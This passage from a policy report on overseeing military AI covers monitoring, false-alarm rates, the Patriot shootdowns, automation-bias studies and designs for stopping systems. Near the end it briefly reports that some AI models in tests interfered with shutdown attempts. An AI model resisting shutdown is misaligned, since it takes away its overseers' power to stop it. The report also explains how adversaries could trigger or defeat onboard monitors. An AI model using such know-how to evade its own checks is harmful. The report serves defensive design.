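A programme has to look beyond the system to find unintended consequences. Incident reports are one source, if soldiers know what to report and don't expect punishment for it. Assessments of civilian harm are another. Investigators can compare images from before and after an operation, interview witnesses and examine hospital records, then work back from the harm to the system's logs. The logs are useful only if they record the software version, the system's marks and what the analyst did with them.

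Detecting unintended consequences is much harder than monitoring inputs or behaviour, partly because the effects may appear late and far from the system. Suppose false marks from the hypothetical detector repeatedly send a second drone over a village, and the farmers become too frightened to harvest their crops. The analysts may never hear about the harvest, because nothing on their screens changes and the farmers don't know that a detector was involved.

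Delay also makes it harder to assign a cause. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human–AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, note that research has paid comparatively little attention to decisions that involve several AI systems and delayed outcomes. In most studies of bias, people make one decision and see the result immediately.

Harm from a system that works correctly is harder still to find, because its error logs are empty. If a detector marks vehicles accurately but leads analysts to neglect people on foot, counting false and missed vehicles will not reveal the problem. The unit would have to compare the analysts' work with and without the detector, for example by counting how many people on foot they report per hour of similar video. This is possible only if someone collected those figures before the detector was introduced.

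### How many alarms are real

Rare events cause the same problem for a monitor as rare military vehicles do for the detector, so even a fairly accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the hypothetical detector processes 10,000 images a day, of which 50 fall outside its defined use. The monitor catches 90 per cent of those 50 and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,950:

True alarms = 0.90 × 50 = 45

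False alarms = 0.02 × 9,950 = 199

Share of alarms that are real = 45 / (45 + 199) ≈ 18 per cent

The monitor also misses 5 of the 50 images it should have caught.

Over ten hours of flying, the analyst would receive an alarm about every two and a half minutes. If each takes a minute to check, checking them all would take more than four hours. The analyst will also learn from experience that an alarm is usually false. An analyst who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 82 per cent of the time, but would miss every real problem.

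A designer can make the monitor less sensitive or add a second check that examines only the images the monitor flagged. The table compares these options using invented error rates.

| Design | True alarms | False alarms | Share real | Images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 45 | 199 | 18% | 5 |
| Less sensitive: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 35 | 20 | 64% | 15 |
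| Original plus an independent second check with the same error rates | 40 or 41 | 4 | 91% | 9 or 10 |

Both changes reduce the analyst's work but cause more of the images that matter to be missed. The figures for the second check are also optimistic, because an odd but harmless image that triggers a false alarm in one check will often trigger one in the other.

Grouping images may be a better choice. If the drone strays over a town, the 50 unusual images will probably come one after another, so the monitor could alert someone only after flagging 10 of the last 50 images. With independent errors at 2 per cent, 50 ordinary images would produce only one false flag on average, so the monitor would almost never reach 10 by chance. However, grouping would delay alerts and miss an isolated problem.

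Simple rules help too, but they can leave the image monitor with a higher share of false alarms. Suppose rules based on the altimeter and clock catch 40 of the 50 unusual images, leaving only 10 for the monitor to find. It catches 9 of them and still raises 199 false alarms, so just 4 per cent of its alarms are real. The system as a whole has improved, but the team should now reset the monitor, or the analyst will have even less reason to trust it.

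The response to an alarm should depend on how likely the alarm is to be correct. A coloured border around the video hardly disrupts an analyst's work, so many false alarms are acceptable. An alarm that takes the detector off the screen needs to be correct much more often, unless the analyst can easily manage without the detector.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Air defence crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq faced much worse odds. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, reported that American Patriot batteries engaged enemy ballistic missiles 9 times in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. Together, about 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to cause a disaster. By the formula for trials without a failure, a team would need about three million such trials to demonstrate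 an error rate below one in a million.

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. Their software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot fired at a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculated that 2 of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. Yet the Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it had engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas. Monitoring only performance against missiles would have revealed little cause for concern.

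*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry into one shootdown and is the best public account of it. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when its speed, height and path matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

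The battery sent a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't reply. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's identification system had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler version of the system. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture that might have shown the Tornado to be friendly.

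The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms.

US Central Command's inquiry found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It attributed the mistaken identification to the Tornado's failed transponder. The British inquiry agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the shooting, but listed the failure as only one of eight groups of contributory factors. Its list is more useful to an assessor because it includes several points at which someone could have detected the problem before the crew's final minute.

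Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, pointed out that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Developers didn't fully fix this in later software, and operator training didn't cover it. Instead, Patriot's culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." He diagnosed automation bias, meaning that operators relied on the system more than its accuracy justified, but warned against blaming them too much because they had largely done what the Army had trained them to do.

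Programmers wrote the rules that served as criteria in the Tornado case, so the incident provides little evidence about the errors of models that learn from data. It provides much more about human monitors, since the crew had the authority to hold fire but little time and no reliable second source of information.

### Experiments on trust in AI advice

Experiments can separate trust in a machine from the many other factors in a real accident. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), one of the largest in a military setting, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city residents.

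Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI system then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

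Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject become overconfident. For a defence ministry, this pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make some operators more likely to defer to it.

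These percentages include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they are not error rates. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds. With two possible answers, that is barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to a group closer to the people who would use such systems, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the public. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated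 rates of about 8 and 18 per cent.

The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice, which both groups rejected in about 45 per cent of trials. This may be algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when the evidence favours it, but the study can't show whether participants distrusted AI or were confident in their first answers. Rejecting good advice can be just as harmful as accepting bad advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected that output and shot the plane down.

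Training is a plausible reason for the cadets' better results, but the study doesn't prove it. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the cadets they contacted took part. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole.

The study also tested only errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice. It couldn't test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the system didn't warn them, and this is a serious limitation for judging human monitors. The hypothetical analyst who stops looking at unmarked parts of the picture is making an error of omission, and a more accurate detector might make such errors more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with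 systems whose accuracy varied.

Experienced soldiers may distrust AI too much. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real AI targeting tool, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. They also found that explanations from the system reduced the aversion.

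Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, which he conducted with two colleagues. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI tool. More detailed information removed the difference. He found no automation bias but cautions that this was a single study. Willingness to approve a strike also doesn't show whether approving it was right. If the tool's recommendation was bad, the soldiers' reluctance was useful and a persuasive explanation could do harm.

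Other studies disagree on how much people defer to AI. In two simulations reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants classified people as enemies or civilians, and reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed at random. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, found that many participants questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none described following its advice blindly. What participants say is weaker evidence than what they choose, because people are not always aware of what influenced them. The Australian Army Research Centre monitored choices in realistic simulations, and concluded that people might not take an AI tool's data into account at all.

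Differences between participants may explain some of this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all had experts doing tasks from their own field, while several of the nine relied on online workers with no stake in the result. Patriot crews don't fit this pattern, since they were professionals doing their own jobs in a war. But their organisation had taught them to trust the software, and Kahn and colleagues warn that such procedures can cause harm even when individual operators are not biased. An assessor should therefore read the training manual as well as test the operators.

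### AI targeting tools in recent wars

Evidence from wars is more relevant than a survey but much less complete. Armed forces use AI to help choose targets. Kahn and colleagues state that Israel used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003.

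Public knowledge of the American Maven system's role in the 2026 war with Iran comes mainly from press reports and official statements. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that Central Command used Maven extensively to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that AI tools could cut such processes to seconds, but that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. His statement does not include how much time those people have to decide or how often they reject the software's advice.

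The most serious allegations concern Gaza, where early reports claimed operators had only seconds to review Lavender's recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a later newspaper investigation and think this claim was probably incorrect. They attribute the results to the confidence levels Israeli commanders were prepared to accept. If they are right, the important decision came before any operator saw a name, and an inquiry would have to examine who set the confidence threshold and what error rate they expected.

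It is also not established how far these tools contributed to the number of civilian deaths. As far as is publicly known, neither armed force has released enough data for outsiders to calculate error rates or compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not. Some of these tools also fall outside the American directive on autonomous weapons, so its requirements for monitoring weapons in service don't apply to them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive doesn't cover systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank options for commanders.

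Shereshevsky and his colleague Yuval Shany argue that AI can increase destruction even if every strike is lawful, an effect that might not appear even in perfect error data. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require armed forces to attack all of them. In the past, the effort of finding targets kept their number down. In Shereshevsky's illustration, people might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. Monitors who judged each strike separately might find no fault, so they would also need to track total strikes and total civilian harm.

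Shereshevsky presents this argument as theory rather than an empirical finding. He leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without AI, or would attack as many targets as their staff could find. Total figures alone are not enough to tell, because an army may strike more often for reasons unrelated to its software.

### Avoiding harm before use

The duty to avoid unintended consequences starts before anyone uses the system. A team doing hazard analysis can start with a fault and trace what might follow, as when the hypothetical detector mistakes a tractor for a truck and a second drone goes to investigate. The team can also start with a harm and work out how it could happen even if every component worked correctly. The second approach is more likely to identify the risk that the analyst stops looking at the rest of the picture.

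An exercise could test whether that concern is real. Analysts would watch recorded video containing 20 people on foot, and only half the analysts would see the invented detector's marks. If analysts without the marks found an average of 18 people and analysts with them found 11, the team could change the display or assign a second analyst. Exercises should also include situations that participants don't expect. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises" after the Patriot shootings.

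Limits on use can reduce harm even if nobody knows what will cause it. The board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which protect pilots whether the danger comes from a broken transponder, a software error or a nervous crew. A unit using the hypothetical detector could limit how many extra surveillance flights the marks may trigger in a day without a commander's approval.

Shereshevsky and Shany propose stricter limits for targeting tools, such as presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or permitting such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is difficult to define, and that the rule could unintentionally encourage an enemy to place more of its forces among civilians.

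Nobody can specify an unforeseen effect in advance, which is an objection to the whole idea of avoidance, but people often call a consequence unforeseen when someone in the organisation had foreseen it. Tests had revealed Patriot's classification errors years before the war, and many training exercises had shown that the identification system worked poorly. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix. An assessor can check whether known faults reach operators and whether anyone has the money and authority to fix them.

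To detect effects that really are new, a programme can start small. One unit could use the detector for several months, with full logs and regular interviews, before the rest of the army received it. This would delay any benefits but expose fewer people to a mistake. It would not reveal effects that depend on scale, such as the growth in lawful strikes that worries Shereshevsky, because those may appear only after many units have adopted the tool.

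## Disengaging or deactivating a system

Even a small trial needs a way to stop the system when something goes wrong. The US Department of Defense's governability principle requires one but doesn't describe it, and the department dropped the words "human or automated" from the draft. Designers therefore have to decide what triggers the stop, whether a person or software carries it out, what the system does next, how people work without it, and who may restart it.

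### Planning the stop

For the invented vehicle detector, a plan might look like this:

| Trigger | Who or what acts | Fallback state | How work continues | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone climbs above 2,000 metres | Software on board | Video without marks | Analyst searches by eye | Software, once below 1,900 metres |
| Monitor reports unfamiliar images | Software on board | Marks shown with a warning, coordinates held | Analyst confirms each mark | Analyst |
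| Repeated false marks | Analyst | Detector off the live video | A second analyst joins | Shift supervisor, after a check of recent marks |
| Suspected tampering | Security officer | Every drone with that version shuts the detector down | Unit returns to an earlier version or works by hand | The official who approved the system |

The first three rows disengage the detector, and the last deactivates it. The fallback state has to be safe, which often rules out cutting the power. A ground vehicle can stop where it is, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback may be to circle in clear air.

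Restarting needs as much thought as stopping. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) distinguish unlatched designs, which return to normal as soon as the danger has passed, from latched designs, which wait for a separate condition such as a human decision. An unlatched detector flying near 2,000 metres could switch on and off every few seconds. The 100-metre gap in the table prevents this. A latched stop suits an unexplained fault better, because a detector that seems normal again may still be faulty.

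### Run-time assurance

Engineers can build a reliable automatic stop even for a system that is too complex to verify fully. In run-time assurance, a simple, verified monitor watches a complex controller and hands control to a verified backup before the system crosses a limit. The complex controller may be a neural network, conventional software or a human pilot. One example from Hobbs and colleagues is a car driving towards a wall:

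1. Engineers choose a limit that the system must never cross. Here, the car must not hit the wall.
2. They design a simple backup, such as full braking, and verify that it works.
3. They calculate the last point at which the backup could still prevent a crash.
4. As the car moves, the monitor compares its speed and position with that point. While there is room to stop, the driver's commands pass through unchanged.
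5. Just before the last point, a switch overrides the driver and applies the brakes.
6. The backup keeps control until the car meets the condition for handing it back.

The third step is to calculate how far from the wall the switch must act. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, that distance is 400/16, or 25 metres. If the monitor and brakes take a tenth of a second to react, the car travels another 2 metres, so the switch has to act at least 27 metres from the wall. At that speed, a car 10 metres away hasn't hit anything yet, but no backup can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to predict where the system is heading as well as check where it is.

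Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, and they needn't repeat this work when the complex controller changes, which is useful for a programme that retrains its model overnight. But the method guarantees only that the system stays within the chosen limit, and only if the calculation matches reality. On a wet road that halved the braking rate, the car would need 50 metres to stop. Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

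The Boeing 777 already uses a similar arrangement, according to *Certified Control* (2021). It has a complex controller for normal flight and a secondary one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which concerns an F-16 test aircraft, describes some existing mechanisms as disruptive because they take all authority from the pilot and switch to a fixed manoeuvre. Other designs change the pilot's command only as much as safety requires, which is smoother but needs more computing power.

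Different layers can also monitor different dangers. The design in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) has one automatic monitor for the aircraft's speed and angles, and another for collisions and geographical boundaries. A human safety pilot backs up the second monitor, which has to act within the thresholds of both the first monitor and the pilot. Otherwise the pilot might always take over first, leaving the automatic protection untested.

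Run-time assurance suits limits that a simple program can check. On the hypothetical drone, it could enforce the height limit, keep the detector out of towns or cap the number of coordinates sent per hour. It could not check whether each mark was correct, because a simple program that reliably distinguished tractors from military trucks would make the detector unnecessary.

### The Air Force's collision-avoidance system

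In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Unconscious, he could not respond to the cockpit warning or to his instructor, who was shouting over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

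Auto GCAS applies run-time assurance to a human controller. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety margin. If the path meets the terrain or the margin, the system flies the manoeuvre and hands back control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. The pilot can interrupt the recovery or turn the system off.

The designers ranked the collision-avoidance system's requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. Non-interference ranks above collision prevention because pilots won't keep using a system that seizes control during a landing. Under the first requirement, the system must not act during aerial refuelling or when a component it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit might otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

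To find out when an automatic recovery would annoy pilots, researchers in a 1995 study had them dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from this that Auto GCAS should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would be too late. By then, an alert pilot would already have acted. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

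Before fielding, testers flew 141 hours and carried out about 1,600 automatic recoveries, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Even if all 1,600 were successful and independent, they would show only that the failure rate was below about 0.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This is good evidence for the tested conditions, but similar tests for a new aircraft or manoeuvre would be expensive.

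The F-16 version of the system entered service in 2014, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Before fielding, officials had projected that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet, according to DefenceTalk, so it has already exceeded the projection for lives. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives a higher aircraft total of 12 F-16s and three F-22s.

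These are counts of successes, and the laboratory that publishes the first count helped develop the system. They don't include crashes that the system failed to prevent or recoveries that were unnecessary, so they don't measure how often it was wrong. It is also hard to know what a conscious pilot would have done in the final second. But in cases like the one in 2016, there is little doubt that the automatic stop worked and that relying on a human to stop would have failed.

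Auto GCAS had two advantages that many military AI systems lack. The ground doesn't move, and pulling up is nearly always safer than hitting it. It also doesn't need to communicate with anyone during a recovery, whereas a later version that also prevents midair collisions requires aircraft to share their positions. In *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, the laboratory reported that the later version's software had passed flight tests in 2017 but still lacked a suitable encrypted data link for use in service.

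### A time budget for the detector

Whether a human stop is good enough depends on how long it takes. Suppose the hypothetical detector starts sending false coordinates to its planning tool, which in this version runs on the drone and acts on coordinates after 60 seconds. An onboard monitor has to recognise the fault. For a human to stop the system, the radio link must then carry a warning to the operator and the stop command back to the drone.

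| Step | Human stop | Automatic hold on board |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the fault | 45 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Send the warning and command over the link | 2 seconds | none |
| Operator understands and decides | 20 seconds | none |
| Stop takes effect | 1 second | 1 second |
| Total | 68 seconds | 46 seconds |

The human stop takes effect 8 seconds after the tool has acted on the first false coordinates, while the automatic hold takes effect 14 seconds before the tool would act on them. The hold has to freeze coordinates already waiting in the planning tool as well as new ones, or the tool will still act on the first false report.

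The operator would have to respond in less than 12 seconds, which leaves little time to look at the picture. A bigger stop button would not help much, because the stop itself takes only a second. If the planning tool instead waited 90 seconds before acting, the human stop would have a margin of 22 seconds, but every extra surveillance flight would start half a minute later. That delay may be acceptable for a flight to look at a truck.

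Using an average response time in this calculation is dangerous. If the operator takes 20 seconds on average, some responses will take much longer, especially late in a shift. The programme should instead use a slow but realistic time, measured in an exercise where operators have other work to do and don't expect the fault.

Recognition takes the most time, partly because the monitor waits for several odd images before it reacts. A monitor that reacted to the first one might recognise the fault in 5 seconds and reduce the human total to 28 seconds, but it would also react to many harmless images.

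### When the hold fires wrongly

The monitor described earlier raised 199 false alarms over a ten-hour day. If each alarm triggered an automatic two-minute hold and the holds didn't overlap, the false alarms alone would block the hypothetical detector's coordinates for 398 minutes. The less sensitive version, with 20 false alarms, would block them for 40 minutes, but it would miss more of the unusual images.

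During a false hold, the analyst has to confirm marks by hand and may miss a real military truck elsewhere in the picture. The second drone leaves late, and the truck may be gone before the drone arrives. Operators who lose the tool many times a day may also find a way to disable the hold, as the F-16 pilot predicted for Auto GCAS.

The right balance depends on the system. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the fighter aircraft with a lift whose doors reopen when they detect a person. The lift can tolerate many false alarms because people can usually take the stairs. A gun that defends a ship can tolerate far fewer, since holding fire because of a false alarm during a missile attack could sink the ship. Its designers might prefer to stop it from choosing new targets but let it keep engaging incoming missiles.

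A partial hold is often less disruptive than a full one. Holding the hypothetical detector's coordinates while leaving its marks on the screen prevents automatic action but keeps the analyst informed. But if the marks are misleading, leaving them on the screen could prolong the harm, even with a warning.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The time available to stop a system matters more when software initiates the action. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how American forces choose targets. The document is unclassified but not public, and public knowledge of it comes mainly from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine says a human in the loop currently initiates actions. It envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

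Under the current arrangement, nothing happens if the operator is busy, asleep or cut off. Once AI initiates actions, an action may proceed when the operator does not respond, so the operator has to notice a problem and stop the action in time. The hypothetical drone already works this way, because its planning tool acts after 60 seconds unless something stops it. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting might move faster than humans could authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

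A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing present practice and the disputed passages are in a chapter on the future. People could also disagree about which decisions are critical. Launching a second surveillance drone might not count as one, even if its pictures later led to a strike.

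The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Directive 3000.09, which the department is supposed to be revising, might provide them for weapons.

More automation could also improve how a system is stopped. Some targeting experts suggested that software automatically check proposed targets against public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. If the software also held each flagged target until that person had looked at it, the process would pause automatically and need a human to restart it. The map would need to be current, and an enemy might be able to edit it.

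### Lost links, released weapons and swarms

An operator cannot stop a system by radio if the link has failed. One remedy is a "heartbeat", a regular signal whose absence reveals a failure. Hobbs and colleagues describe heartbeats between components, and the same method can work between a drone and its operator. If the hypothetical drone received no signal for ten seconds, it could hold its coordinates and circle, then fly home after ten minutes. If the planning tool were on the ground, it would need its own timer. Otherwise, it might act on false coordinates received just before the link failed.

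An enemy could then stop the detector by jamming the radio. That may be acceptable for a surveillance drone but not for a ship's defences, which an enemy would be most likely to jam just before an attack. Those defences might have to keep operating without the link, within limits their commander set beforehand. The commander should know that nobody will be able to change those limits during the attack.

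Some actions can't be stopped once they start. A shell can't be recalled in flight, and a guided missile can be diverted only if its designers provided for this. The time budget for stopping a weapon that can't be recalled therefore ends at release, not at impact. If the hypothetical detector sent coordinates to artillery, switching it off while shells were in the air would prevent later strikes on its targets but not the one already under way.

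A command to stop a swarm has to reach every drone in it. If each of 50 drones has a 98 per cent chance of receiving the command, independently of the others, the probability that all 50 receive it is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. Sending the command twice raises this to about 98 per cent if the two attempts are independent. Under jamming they probably won't be, because drones that missed the first message are likely to miss the second.

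Each drone in a swarm needs its own limits and its own way to stop. Designers also have to consider what the other drones do when one stops. If the swarm automatically reassigns work, an operator who deactivates a faulty drone may only pass its false target to another drone, so stopping a drone must also cancel its task.

### Suppliers and units that depend on the tool

A model that runs on a supplier's computers can stop working because of an outage, a missed payment or a change in the supplier's terms. A unit that has planned how to shut a system down itself may not have planned for losing it in these ways. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research, raised this concern in February 2026 during a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. CBS News' *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon feud* quotes him as worrying that forces would get used to a model and then find that company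 restrictions prevented its use in an urgent situation.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using the company's products. Officials did not confirm that it had stopped until 5 October, more than seven months later. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran in the last days before then, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's reprint of the BBC report.

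One reason was that Claude had become part of the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to organise intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such tools are "not just plug and play". In mid-September the department was still moving its classified work to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

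This case is a poor test of an emergency stop because the reason for removal was a dispute over permitted uses, not a dangerous fault, and a war with Iran began the day after the order. An official willing to accept the disruption could probably have disconnected the model much faster. But the case suggests that a ministry can find a system hard to do without even when it has full legal authority to deactivate it.

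Having a backup makes it easier to use the authority to disengage or deactivate a system. A unit could keep an earlier version of the model, a second supplier's product, a simpler program or enough trained people to do the work by hand. The backup has to be different enough not to fail for the same reason as the original. A detector is a poor backup for another one trained on the same faulty video. A second supplier's model helps only if testers have already tried it in the same tool.

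Manual work is the most independent backup, but people lose skills they don't practise, and commanders may reassign staff once software has replaced them. A unit that has lost those skills or staff can't easily return to manual work during a battle.

A unit can measure how much it depends on a tool by switching it off without warning during an exercise. Suppose analysts can cover 12 areas in a shift with the hypothetical detector, but only 4 without it. The commander knows that switching the detector off will leave 8 areas unwatched and can decide in advance which ones. If that gap is unacceptable, the unit isn't ready to rely on the detector, because someone would be under strong pressure to leave a faulty system running.

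### A stop channel as a target

An enemy could try to seize any channel that a friendly operator can use to stop a system. Having few channels, with strict checks on who may use them, makes the system more secure, but having several that work quickly under stress makes it more governable. According to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), the June 2026 presidential memorandum calls for AI to be both controllable and protected from unauthorised interference.

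The hypothetical drone could require a code before it accepted a stop command. This would keep out some attackers, but if the operator took ten seconds to enter the code, the human stop would take 78 seconds instead of 68. A device that signed commands automatically would be quicker, but an enemy who captured the device could use it. Requiring two people to authorize a stop would make misuse harder still, but might make the stop useless in an emergency.

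Different commands can have different checks. For the hypothetical detector, an analyst could stop one drone immediately, while stopping the whole fleet would require two people. Restarting could also require stronger proof of identity than stopping, since an enemy who can only stop the detector causes less harm than one who can restart a poisoned version. For a ship's defences, a false stop could be catastrophic, so stopping would need strong checks too.

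An automatic hold on board the drone avoids the radio channel, but an enemy can still attack it. An enemy that knew what triggered the hold could send false navigation signals that placed the drone over a town, or paint trucks in patterns that the monitor would register as unfamiliar. The best protection may be to make the fallback state less useful to an enemy. If an enemy that seizes control of the stop can remove only the marks and not the video, it gains much less than it would by blinding the drone.

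The off switch also has to be independent of the system it controls. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the switch should work even if the model interferes. For the detector, a separate processor could cut the connection to the planning tool.

The Anthropic dispute led to a court ruling on a related question, whether a supplier's control over its model is itself a security risk. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said in a court filing that it had no "kill switch" and no visibility into its models once the Pentagon had deployed them. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. In September 2026 an appeals court in Washington nonetheless upheld the government's designation of the company as a supply chain risk, by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation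 Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the D.C. Circuit majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that its motives were not the issue. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the legal test is whether a supplier's actions could deny, disrupt or limit functions the government considers necessary. A California court had ruled for Anthropic in August on a separate designation under a different law, and the company has since challenged the Washington decision.

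The case was about restrictions on use, not emergency stops, so it doesn't settle how courts would treat a supplier's off switch. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault may need an update channel to repair it, and under this reasoning the same channel can count against the supplier. A contract could resolve part of the conflict by letting the supplier recommend a stop or prepare an update, but letting only the department carry out either one. The department would then need someone on duty with the authority and technical knowledge to act on the supplier's warning, and the time budget would have to include that person's response time.

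## Checking whether a defence ministry meets its own requirements

An outsider can rarely find out whether a unit has someone on duty who could act on a supplier's warning, because armed forces keep such details secret. The institutions around a system are easier to check. An auditor, legislator or ally can ask whether the ministry's principles are binding, whether an office is responsible for them, whether projects turn them into requirements, and whether anyone monitors the systems in service.

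The team behind the invented vehicle detector might answer each question with weak or strong evidence:

| Question | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do the principles bind the team? | The project plan quotes them | A directive or contract clause that requires them, and a list of any waivers |
| Does an office own them? | An organisation chart | A named official, and a decision that this official changed |
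| Do the requirements match them? | A statement that the project is "aligned" | Numbered requirements, each with a test result |
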